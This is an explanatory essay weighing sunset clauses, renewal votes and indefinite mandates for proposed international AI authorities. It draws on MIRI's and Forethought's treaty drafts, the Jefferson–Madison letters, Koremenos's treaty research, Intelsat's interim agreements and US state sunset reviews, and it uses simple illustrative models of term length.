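# Sunset clauses and periodic renewal as alternatives to permanent international AI bodies

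## The choice between permanent and temporary AI bodies

A sunset clause ends a law, power or institution on a set date unless those in charge renew it. Some statutes and treaties contain such clauses. The alternative is to set no end date and rely on later amendment or abolition if the measure turns out badly.

Several groups have proposed international bodies with binding powers over the development of advanced AI. Such a body, here called an *AI authority*, might license or forbid the training of new models, inspect data centres, or build the most capable systems itself. No AI authority exists yet. The founders of one would have to decide not only its powers and voting rules but also whether it should last until someone abolishes it or expire after a fixed term unless its members renew it.

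### Year ten, if nobody acts

Suppose forty states set up an AI authority in 2030. It licenses large training runs, the long computations that developers use to produce new AI models, and its inspectors can enter data centres. Ten years later, its members hold no vote, agree no amendment and give no notice of withdrawal. Whether the authority continues depends on the provisions its founders wrote.

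| Provision | What it is | The authority in 2040, if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause (ten years) | Ends the mandate on a set date unless members renew it | The mandate ends, and licensing and inspection lose their legal basis |
| Renewal vote | The decision to continue a mandate beyond its end date | No vote takes place, so the end date takes effect |
| Scheduled review | A required re-examination that leaves the mandate in force if members decide nothing | The authority carries on, whether or not the review produced anything |
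| Withdrawal clause | Lets one member leave after giving notice, while the agreement continues for the rest | All forty states are still members, with the same duties |
| Indefinite mandate | Sets no end date, though members may still amend the mandate, leave or abolish the body | The authority carries on |

The right-hand column gives the *default outcome*, which is what happens to the body if its members decide nothing. A mandate *lapses* when it ends because nobody renewed it in time.

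The default matters most when members disagree. Suppose an authority has forty member states, major decisions need a two-thirds majority (27 votes), and members split twenty to twenty on whether to keep it. Under a sunset clause the authority expires because its supporters lack the votes to renew it, while under an indefinite mandate it survives because its opponents lack the votes to abolish it. Founders who choose the default therefore decide which side will later have to persuade the other.

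Designs usually combine several of these provisions. A treaty can have an indefinite mandate, a review every few years and a withdrawal clause. An institution with no end date can also hold some powers that expire.

### Why an end date could be dangerous

Once people know how to build an AI system that could kill or permanently disempower humanity, they cannot unlearn it. The chips, methods and trained engineers will still exist after a ten-year mandate ends. If any developer in any country built such a system, that would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it could not be undone. If all of this is right, an authority that prevents such systems for ten years and then lapses for one may have achieved very little, because the catastrophe could happen in that year.

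Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) supply much of the detail behind this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. Their draft treaty would prohibit both training runs above a set amount of computation and research that advances toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

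They think the world may need the halt for decades, because nobody can say how long it will take to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In their view, a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might still fall short. Leaders who agreed to a long halt could end it early if they decided a shorter one was acceptable. Extending a halt that is about to expire is harder because it requires a new agreement among rivals, at least one of whom may by then prefer to race.

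Progress in methods would also make a late lapse worse than an early one. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. Ten years of that would reduce it by a factor of about 59,000, and a small company could then carry out a project that once required a giant data centre. The extrapolation is crude, and the draft treaty restricts research in order to break the trend. But even a much slower decline would make a lapse in year ten more dangerous than the open race of year one, unless safety research had advanced as fast.

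The strength of this argument depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans on all tasks. But even if every premise is true, the argument supports only permanent limits, not a permanent institution. There would be no gap if a successor took over the same limits on the day the old authority closed.

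An indefinite mandate does not guarantee continuity either. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed for an unlimited duration. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

### Why a permanent first design could be worse

Nobody has ever run an international AI authority, and its founders would have to set voting shares, thresholds and inspection rights before the AI systems it would govern existed. They would presumably get some of these wrong. Such mistakes are tolerable in most institutions because officials retire, rivals catch up, members leave and someone eventually rewrites the rules.

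The philosopher William MacAskill worries that advanced AI could close off those routes. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he argues that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human workers can do, to make commitments that bind indefinitely. An AI system that enforces a rule need not age or stop enforcing it. MacAskill concludes that people should make their large commitments explicitly temporary, especially where they lack the wisdom to recognize the right decision. His examples are the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space, and he adds that the governance of a project to build AGI could be another.

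A later note from the same research organisation, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains how a first design might become entrenched. Whoever first builds AGI must decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious answer is the project's own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project could gain enough of an advantage to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries or prevent anyone else from catching up. The board would then be a world government in effect, and the rules its founders drafted for a technology project would serve as its constitution. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it much better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. The note therefore favours an openly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years.

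Forethought describes these implications as weakly held and says they apply only to readers who take the world-government scenario seriously. The argument also has a difficulty, because a project strong enough to entrench its first design is probably strong enough to ignore that design's expiry date. The date would have to take effect early, while other states could still enforce it, or those states would need leverage that does not depend on the project's cooperation.

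The two cases differ partly because they concern different kinds of bodies. MIRI's body would exist to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so the main danger is a gap in the prohibition. Forethought's would build and own AGI, so the greater danger is that its owners never give up control. An authority that both restricted outside developers and ran its own AI project would face both dangers, and a single end date for the whole institution would not distinguish between them.

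### Jefferson's nineteen years and Madison's reply

MacAskill supports temporary commitments with a quotation from Thomas Jefferson's side of an exchange in 1789 and 1790 that covered many of the same questions.

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and live off what it yields without owning it. Jefferson reasoned that a man has no right to load his land with debts that his successors must pay, because he could then use up in his lifetime what belongs to people not yet born. He concluded that a society has no right to do so either, since it has no rights beyond those of its members.

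Jefferson calculated how long a law could rightfully last. Using a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. It would have 348,417 people above the age of 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years, after which the adults who made a decision would no longer be a majority. He applied the figure first to public debt and then to constitutions and laws. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force and not of right".

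Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation can simply repeal what it dislikes. He answered that repeal would be an adequate substitute for an end date if the will of the majority always prevailed without obstruction, but that this is true of no form of government. Representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and private interests lead representatives astray. He concluded that a law with an end date is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". This argument concerns what happens to a law by default, and it does not depend on any view about the rights of the dead.

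Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, replied on 4 February 1790 that the idea was a great one but that he doubted it would work. He thought a government that had to be re-founded at fixed intervals would lose the respect that comes with age and would breed factions that might not otherwise exist. It could also fall into an interregnum, with no valid government, if it was not renewed in time.

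Debts called for an exception in principle as well. Some pay for things that benefit the unborn, such as repelling a conquest, which was Madison's example. It is fair for descendants to bear part of the cost, and 19 years might be too short a time to pay off the debt.

His objection to expiry dates on ordinary laws was practical. Unless legislators regularly passed new acts before the old ones expired, most property rights would lapse. Each deadline would set off "the most violent struggles" between people who wanted the old rules back and people who wanted new ones. As the date approached, property would lose value and the uncertainty would discourage steady work.

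Madison answered Jefferson's best argument by pointing out that the obstacles that make a bad law hard to repeal also make a good law hard to renew. In his view, an expiry date was a better safeguard than a power of repeal against oppression, but a worse one against anarchy. He preferred the doctrine of tacit assent, by which people consent to existing laws unless they positively object. He admitted that this doctrine had its own dangers, but thought wise institutions could remedy them more easily. He still allowed that expiry could be useful in particular cases, and said he would like the United States to keep the principle in view as a curb on unjust burdens for posterity.

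Jefferson's figure of 19 years does not apply to AI. He derived it from how fast adults die, whereas the modern argument depends on how fast people learn what is wrong with an institution, which might take much less than 19 years in AI. His point about repeal is still relevant, since an international body with many members is at least as hard to reform as a legislature.

Madison's points also apply, one of them with more force than in 1790. A country could have recovered from the disorder of the interregnum he feared, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the world might not recover from a comparable gap in an AI authority's mandate. His remark about debts incurred to repel a conquest also fits a protective body fairly well, because people not yet born would share the benefit. Neither man gave an example of a law that had expired and what followed, so the letters don't show which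 of the two failures is more common.

### What current proposals say about duration

MacAskill makes the broadest proposal, which is to put a reauthorisation clause, in effect a sunset clause with a renewal vote, into any new major law or institution. His example term is 20 years, close to Jefferson's figure, though he would also consider measuring the term in computation performed. The essay is a survey of ideas, and Forethought warns in it that many of them may prove misguided or even harmful on closer study.

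Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) contains a plain-English draft treaty for a multinational project to build AGI. The project would have nine founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany. The treaty would be an *interim agreement*, committing its parties to negotiate a definitive one later. Forethought takes the overall model from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements. The definitive arrangements would be due five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

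If AGI arrived in 2032, negotiators would have until 2037 to settle the permanent constitution of an AGI project. If it arrived in 2044, they would have a year. If it had not arrived by 2045, they would have to settle the constitution without having seen AGI, which defeats the purpose of waiting. The deadline also depends on when AGI arrives, which people may dispute. Forethought's test is whether AI can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, and an expert committee would decide if necessary.

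The clause on definitive arrangements sets no consequence for missing the deadline, so it is unclear whether the interim treaty would lapse or continue. The voting rules make continuation quite plausible. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and amendments to the treaty would need two-thirds. If the definitive arrangements needed the same majority, the United States could block any replacement but could not impose one alone.

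Forethought's proposal would give the other founders some physical leverage, because the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. This partly addresses the worry that a powerful project could ignore its own end date. Even so, Forethought lists its aims in approximate order of importance, and avoiding the lock-in of major decisions comes last, behind political feasibility and a temporary monopoly on AGI.

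Article XV of the MIRI draft treaty provides that the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration", a formula that Scher and colleagues trace to the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member may leave on 12 months' notice, subject to strict conditions. Article XIV provides for a review conference three years after the treaty enters into force and every three years after that. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval than the five years customary under the nuclear and biological weapons treaties because AI changes quickly, and they say three years may still be too long.

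The imaginary authority would have held reviews in years three, six and nine, and if none of them produced a decision, the limits would still stand in year ten. Amendments need consensus on an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it would also let either government keep the limits after the danger had passed.

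Yet the drafters intend the halt to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they leave the exact conditions for lifting it open to debate. The treaty itself has unlimited legal duration and sets no date for the halt to end. It does put a time limit on the power that one official could most easily misuse. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change key thresholds in an emergency, but the change lasts at most thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

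The AI bodies that the United Nations has already created are much weaker. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* reports that the General Assembly adopted a resolution on 26 August 2025 to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's main task is to write one policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it also updates the Assembly on its work up to twice a year. It has no authority to license, inspect or forbid anything.

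The panel's three-year term applies to its members, not to the panel itself. A July 2025 draft of the resolution (UN General Assembly, 2025) establishes a panel of forty members "selected for a term of three years". The first forty serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly will then need to fill their seats, which is a separate decision from whether the panel should exist.

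The appointments could still turn into a contest of that kind. The United States forced a recorded vote on the first group and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed.

On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, released a joint statement that 20 countries and the European Union endorsed. The United States, China and India did not sign. The signatories asked UN members to explore a new international institution for AI, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Since the request is only to explore the idea, the institution's powers, membership and duration are all still to be negotiated.

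## Why states put end dates in treaties, and how long a term should be

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that the typical one has a finite duration. She notes that this seems to contradict a common view in her field, that governments make promises credible by limiting their own future choices. A promise that expires after five years limits those choices less than a permanent one. International agreements last indefinitely by default, so states that want an end date have to write one in.

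### Signing first and learning later

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos used a formal model to explain why states put end dates in treaties. In the model, all the states would gain from an agreement, but they do not know how the gains will be divided once it takes effect. Under a permanent agreement, each would risk receiving a small share forever and might refuse to sign. A limited term caps that loss, because the states can renegotiate the division after seeing how the agreement works in practice. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more likely they are to want a limited term and a renegotiation.

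Suppose an agreement gives two states benefits worth 100 a year in total. They expect an even split, but one may turn out to receive 70 and the other 30, and neither knows which. A state that could accept 30 a year for five years might well refuse to risk it for fifty. If the term is five years, both states can see the actual split when it ends, and the one with the smaller share can ask for better terms. The other has a reason to consider the request, because the agreement ends unless both sign again.

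Noise weakens this argument, because a limited term is worth less to the parties if they will have learned little by the time it ends. Koremenos uses the word for variation in outcomes that does not come from the agreement, which makes the agreement's own effects harder to learn. In the example, suppose each state's yearly result also swings at random, with a standard deviation of 10. The random part of a five-year average is then about 4.5 (10 divided by √5), which is small compared with the 20-point gap between 70 and 50, so the states can tell who is winning. If the standard deviation is 60 instead, the random part of the average is about 27, and they can't. They would need 180 years of results to be as sure as they were after five years in the first case.

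Within a few years, members of an AI authority would probably know whose companies had lost licences, how intrusive the inspectors were and who kept losing votes, but much less about whether the authority had prevented a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe without the authority were 1% a year, ten years would pass safely about 90% of the time anyway, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence that the authority was needed. Tests of AI systems and near misses would provide some more evidence, but members might still understand the burdens far better than the benefits when they voted on renewal, which would bias them against renewing.

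States also use end dates to protect themselves against changes that no party can control and that alter what an agreement is worth. Koremenos treats finite terms as this kind of insurance in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). She predicts that states will use finite terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when those terms are more burdensome. Volatility can count for or against an end date, because lasting changes in who gains are a reason to renegotiate, while temporary swings only make it harder to see whether anything has changed.

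The countries negotiating the 1962 International Coffee Agreement faced a lasting shift in coffee production, which Koremenos describes in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019). The agreement gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price of coffee, and importing countries policed the quotas. The quotas also determined voting weights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African exporters, whose production was growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. Koremenos thinks the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. The parties settled on a limited term with a renegotiation, and they changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 agreement.

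She also thinks the United States would quite probably have stayed out of a permanent coffee agreement. It was willing to compromise its free-market principles because it feared that unstable prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War, and a compromise lasting a few years was easier to accept than a permanent one.

Koremenos concludes that durability should be judged by how long cooperation lasts, not by the length of any single agreement. Cooperation can last through a series of short agreements, while a permanent agreement can be so vague that it requires very little of anyone. This argument is persuasive for coffee, because a gap between agreements would have lost some exporters money but they could still have signed a new one later. It is less persuasive for AI if MIRI is right about the danger of a gap.

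But her work suggests a different comparison from the one in the previous section. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, states that are very uncertain about the consequences of cooperation often find it too risky to begin without a finite term. Governments are uncertain about AI, so the realistic alternative to a temporary AI authority may be no authority at all, at least for powers as strong as licensing and inspection.

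A withdrawal clause also limits what a state risks by signing. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, distinguishes tools that one state can use alone from those that need a collective decision. A right to withdraw mainly protects the state that uses it, while a limited term reduces the risk for every party because they all reconsider the treaty at the same time.

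### Which agreements have end dates

Koremenos tested her predictions on a random sample of treaties from four areas. In *The Continent of International Law* (2009), a working paper with the same title as the later book, she describes 145 agreements: 71 on economics, 25 on the environment, 24 on human rights and 25 on security. By 2016 the sample had grown to 234.

Koremenos used two separate teams to study the treaties. One recorded what each text provided, including any end date. The other researched the background and judged what problems the parties had faced. To count an agreement as highly uncertain, this second team had to argue that shocks could substantially change who gained from it, or that nobody knew well how it would work in practice. A 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Øresund, the strait between them, qualified because neither country knew how much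 pollution the water held or how much it could take before the damage became permanent. Koremenos reports that the results strongly supported her predictions about finite terms.

The shares by area partly fit the theory. Over 80% of the economic agreements in the 2016 book have a termination date, and 80% of those in the 2009 sample faced high uncertainty. For environmental agreements, the figures are just over half and 48%. Security agreements fit less well. Coders judged that 68% of them faced high uncertainty, but only about half have a limited duration, with an average term of five years, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*, which cites Koremenos's research. The comparison is rough because the sample grew between the two counts. One possible explanation is that a lapse does more harm in security than in trade, which would make a finite term riskier. An AI authority that restricts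 dangerous systems would resemble a security treaty more than an economic agreement such as a coffee quota.

Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, object that theories like hers leave out existing agreements between the same states. If states design treaties deliberately, they should learn from designs that worked before, so the paper tests whether prior agreements help explain treaty design. Two countries that have renewed a series of five-year agreements may write another five-year term partly because the last ones went well. A researcher who ignored that history could attribute the choice to uncertainty alone. The founders of the first AI authority would have no earlier one to copy, so they would have to borrow from treaties on other subjects, whose terms may suit technologies that change more slowly.

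The data also show only what states chose, not whether they chose well. The sample consists of agreements that entered into force, so it leaves out negotiations that collapsed. Most of these agreements may also be much simpler than one creating an AI authority. Helfer observes that most treaties in a random sample of 142, which Koremenos analysed with a co-author in 2010, are bilateral. Koremenos notes that agreements between two parties may be easier to replace, since negotiating generally gets harder as the number of parties rises. Renewing a treaty with an inspectorate among forty states would be far harder than renewing a trade deal between two.

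### Shorter terms and quicker talks

Negotiators may also choose an end date because it helps them reach agreement sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) compared how long it took to negotiate a random sample of agreements from different issue areas. It found that agreements without a finite duration took twice as long as finite-duration and other short-term agreements.

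The political scientist James Fearon proposed this mechanism, and Koremenos summarises his argument in her working paper. Parties who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, because cheating today loses them future cooperation. But they also have more reason to fight over its terms. If an extra vote is worth 1 unit a year to a government, it is worth 5 under a five-year agreement and 50 under a fifty-year one, ignoring any discount for the future, so the government should be willing to hold out longer when negotiating the fifty-year agreement.

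This is plausible, but the correlation cannot establish it. Permanent agreements may deal with harder or more important problems, which would take longer to negotiate whatever the term. Causation could also run the other way, if negotiators who have spent years on a text make it permanent to avoid renegotiating it. And a sample of completed agreements cannot show whether an end date rescues talks that would otherwise fail.

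States can disagree about the end date itself. Koremenos reports that the United States and the Soviet Union had a long and hard dispute with the states without nuclear weapons over how long the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should last. The superpowers eventually compromised and accepted a finite term.

Bearce and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off between a quicker agreement and one that may last longer. For an AI authority, speed could matter a lot if dangerous systems were close. The drawbacks would include more bargaining later and perhaps weaker compliance in the meantime, since Helfer notes that states put less effort into complying when they fear their partners will leave.

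### Intelsat's interim agreements

The founders of Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, openly accepted that trade-off, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes. In 1962 the US Congress set up COMSAT, a private company, to create a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements.

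The terms heavily favoured the United States. Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic, and the United States received 60.1% of them. The founders' shares would shrink as new members joined, but the agreements guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5%. COMSAT managed the satellites. The allies had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, which required support from at least some Europeans. For a few of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

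In exchange, the United States promised to negotiate definitive agreements later. It convened the first conference in February 1969, the year Intelsat's satellites first covered every inhabited region. A preparatory committee met three times that year to narrow down the rival proposals. A working group then drafted from a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, and a final conference agreed on the text in May 1971. The definitive agreements came into force in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. They also created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems, which the United States had wanted to exclude.

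The interim agreements had taken two years to negotiate. The definitive ones took about two and a half years to reach signature and another year and a half to come into force, so the quick start did not avoid hard bargaining. COMSAT kept the system running throughout, so Intelsat is a poor test of what happens when a mandate simply ends.

The United States gave up its majority even though its negotiators had wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. Forethought's explanation is that the early decisions mattered most to it. The telephone company AT&T had been planning medium-altitude satellites that would mainly have linked rich countries. The US government wanted to reach developing countries and win influence there during the Cold War, so it preferred satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations. Once early control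 had let it choose the system, keeping control was worth less to it.

The United States also gave up little by making the promise, because all the parties expected its technological lead to shrink and it thought it would lose some of its power anyway. It still needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and agree to reserve radio frequencies. A public fight to keep its majority would probably have damaged the goodwill that the project was supposed to create.

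### Would an AI leader make the same trade?

Forethought thinks that the United States might again give up later influence in exchange for speed and early control, this time over AGI, but that it may be less willing to do so if its dominance grows.

That exception could turn out to be the normal case. If AI systems can do much of the work of building better AI systems, whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. In 1964 the United States promised to share power in Intelsat at a later date, when it expected to be weaker. An AI leader might instead expect to be stronger by the time it had to share power, and it would then have little need to keep its promise. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* examines what states concede to reach agreement with a rising power, and treats sunset clauses as one way to change how much a state loses by leaving. The rising powers in Intelsat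 were the followers, but in AI the rising power could be the state that already leads.

Allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites. Forethought points to TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, whose roles in chip-making nobody else can currently fill. This leverage could fade if the United States built its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. That strengthens the case for an early date. Forethought's draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI, which looks late by that standard.

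Setting an early end date conflicts with Koremenos's reason for having one, which is to let the parties first learn how the arrangement works. A state that leads in AI but expects rivals to catch up soon would be in a similar position to the United States in 1964, and might accept a late date and intend to honor it. A state that expects its lead to become permanent would probably refuse any date, or agree to one and later ignore it. Outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of leader they face.

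### A formula for the length of a term

The economist Jo Anna Gray published a model of contract length in 1978, which Koremenos cites. It balances the cost of negotiating a new contract against the cost of working under terms that no longer fit. A similar but much simpler calculation shows how the length of a mandate might depend on these costs. All the numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

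Suppose each renewal costs C, in diplomatic effort and in whatever members concede to each other. The rules fit perfectly on the day of renewal, and the yearly cost of outdated rules then grows by k each year. After t years this cost is running at kt a year, so over a term of T years it adds up to kT²/2. Adding C and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

C/T + kT/2

A longer term spreads the cost of renewal over more years but leaves the rules to age. The average is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

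T = √(2C/k)

With C = 10 and k = 0.2, the best term is 10 years. If the rules go out of date much faster, so that k = 5, the best term falls to 2 years.

Suppose each renewal also has a 5% chance of a lapse that costs 1,000. This adds an expected cost of 50 to each renewal, raising C from 10 to 60. With k = 0.2, the best term rises to about 24 years.

| Case | C | k | Best term (years) | Average yearly cost |
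|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, no risk of lapse | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Fast change, no risk of lapse | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Slow change, 5% risk of lapse | 60 | 0.2 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Fast change, 5% risk of lapse | 60 | 5 | 4.9 | 24.5 |

An AI authority would probably belong in the bottom row, where the rules age quickly and a lapse is dangerous. The formula gives a best term of about five years, but the yearly cost at that term is still roughly twelve times that of the top row.

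Founders would not need to find the exact optimum, because a term half or double the best length raises the average cost by only a quarter. Misjudging the pace of change does more harm. If members kept the ten-year term when k was really 5, the average cost would be 26 a year instead of 10.

The formula also helps to explain why proposals differ so widely. MacAskill suggests reauthorising institutions after 20 years, while MIRI's draft treaty schedules a review every three years. A review that leaves the treaty in force cannot cause a lapse, so members can hold one much more often than a renewal. If a review had the same drawbacks as a renewal, both intervals could be optimal only if rules went out of date about 44 times as fast under the MIRI treaty.

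If a lapse would do enough harm, any ordinary term looks too short. If it did a million units of harm instead of a thousand, the best term with k = 0.2 would be about 707 years, which is effectively an indefinite mandate. This is roughly MIRI's position. But founders could also try to make a lapse less likely. If a lapse did 1,000 units of harm and its probability fell from 5% to 0.1%, the best term would drop from about 24 years to about 10.5, and the rules would keep up better with the technology.

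The calculation can overstate the benefit of renewal, because it assumes that each renewal brings the rules fully up to date. Members who renew an old text unchanged still have the work of holding a vote, and they keep the outdated rules. The calculation also leaves out the time members need to learn how the rules are working. If noise hides the effects of the rules for five years, members with a two-year term have to renegotiate before they know what to change.

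## Whether expiry makes legislatures correct bad laws

Legislatures have had many chances to correct a law at renewal, because they have put end dates on hundreds of agencies and on some of their most disputed laws.

### Two kinds of mistake

Judging whether expiry corrects errors requires knowing how often renewal ends or repairs a bad law and how often it ends a good one.

Suppose 100 bad bodies and 100 good ones each go through five renewals. Each time, legislators end or repair half of the remaining bad bodies and wrongly end 5% of the remaining good ones. If each renewal is independent of the ones before it, the numbers fall like this:

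| Renewals so far | Bad bodies left | Good bodies left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 95 |
| 2 | 25 | 90 |
| 3 | 13 | 86 |
| 4 | 6 | 81 |
| 5 | 3 | 77 |

After five renewals, 3% of the bad bodies and 77% of the good ones survive. Most of the benefit comes early. The first renewal deals with 50 bad bodies and loses 5 good ones, while the fifth deals with about 3 bad bodies and loses about 4 good ones.

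Real renewals would probably end fewer bad bodies than this, because their outcomes are not independent. A bad body that has survived once may have powerful supporters who will protect it again. If half of the bad bodies had supporters who always won, more than 50 of the 100 would still exist after five renewals. But good bodies can turn bad as conditions change, which is a reason to keep reviewing the remaining bodies after the obvious failures have gone.

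The two mistakes may also do different amounts of harm. If keeping a bad body does B units of harm and losing a good one does G, the first renewal prevents 50B units of harm and causes 5G, so it is worth holding if G is less than ten times B. If only one body in five was bad to begin with, G must be less than two and a half times B.

Most ordinary laws probably meet that condition, because a legislature that loses a good law by mistake can pass it again. An AI authority might not meet it. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, G could be thousands of times B, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a good authority could be too high. But B could also be enormous if the authority ran its own AI project and entrenched a bad first design, as Forethought fears, and the ratio of G to B might then be modest again.

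### How Texas reviews its agencies

The idea of giving government agencies end dates is older than sunset laws. McMurtry recounts in *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002) that William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, urged President Franklin Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, because he thought the industries they regulated would otherwise capture them. Roosevelt found this very funny and did nothing. Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982.

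Texas passed its sunset law in 1977, and its system has a reputation as one of the more successful. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* explains that the law gives each agency an expiry date and that the review starts well before it. The agency first writes a report on its own problems. The commission's staff of about 30 then spend three to eight months on each agency, interviewing people, reading performance reports and looking at how other states do the same work. They begin by asking whether Texas still needs the agency.

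The staff then publish their recommendations, and the commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a public hearing. About a month later it votes on whether to keep the agency and what to change, and its decisions go into a bill. If the legislature passes the bill, the agency typically gets another 12 years. If it passes nothing, the agency has one more year, with full powers, to wind up its work.

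The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose functions it merged or moved elsewhere, altogether about one abolition for every six reviews. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counts 79 Texas reviews from 2006 to 2013, after which the legislature eliminated 14 bodies and renewed 65.

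Repairs are more common than abolitions. Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80% of the changes in state law that the commission recommended. The review of 2018–19, for example, found that Texas still regulated alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935, and the number of licences and permits fell from 75 to 36. This was a real correction, but it came only after the sunset process had existed for four decades.

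In 2025 legislators abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill. Reviewers had found that the commission was often passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. The lottery continued because a separate law moved it to the state's licensing department and ordered a narrower review in 2028–29. A legislature can therefore end a failing body without ending its work, provided it passes a law transferring that work in time.

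Most of these figures come from the Sunset Commission, which has an interest in its own success, and they do not show whether each change was an improvement. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that wants smaller government, argues that special interests have used the process to enlarge agencies. It blames the "must pass" provision. Legislators who want an agency to survive have to pass a bill, which gives lobbyists an attractive place to add favours.

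### Why other states gave up

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them, according to a survey by Richard Kearney that McMurtry cites. Reviews took a lot of money and time, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies closed than expected. South Dakota had suspended its law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. Even Texas nearly abolished its Sunset Commission in 1993. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after its legislature found that reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

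In a 2001 survey that drew answers from 45 states, 16 still had a working sunset process and 16 had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs. Eight of the states that had dropped it had replaced it with another kind of legislative review, which kept some of the scrutiny without the automatic end date.

Sunset reviews have disappointed people who hoped for closures because most reviews leave the board or law in place. Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. Legislators eliminated 104 of the boards and laws reviewed, or 21%. Ohio accounts for 79 of these because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio the share is about 11%, and Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing.

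Nobody can work out either error rate from these figures alone. If 20% of boards were bad, and legislators ended half of those and no good ones, they would close 10% of all boards. If only 10% were bad, and legislators ended half of those along with 5% of the good ones, they would close 9.5% of all boards, and nearly half of the closures would be mistakes.

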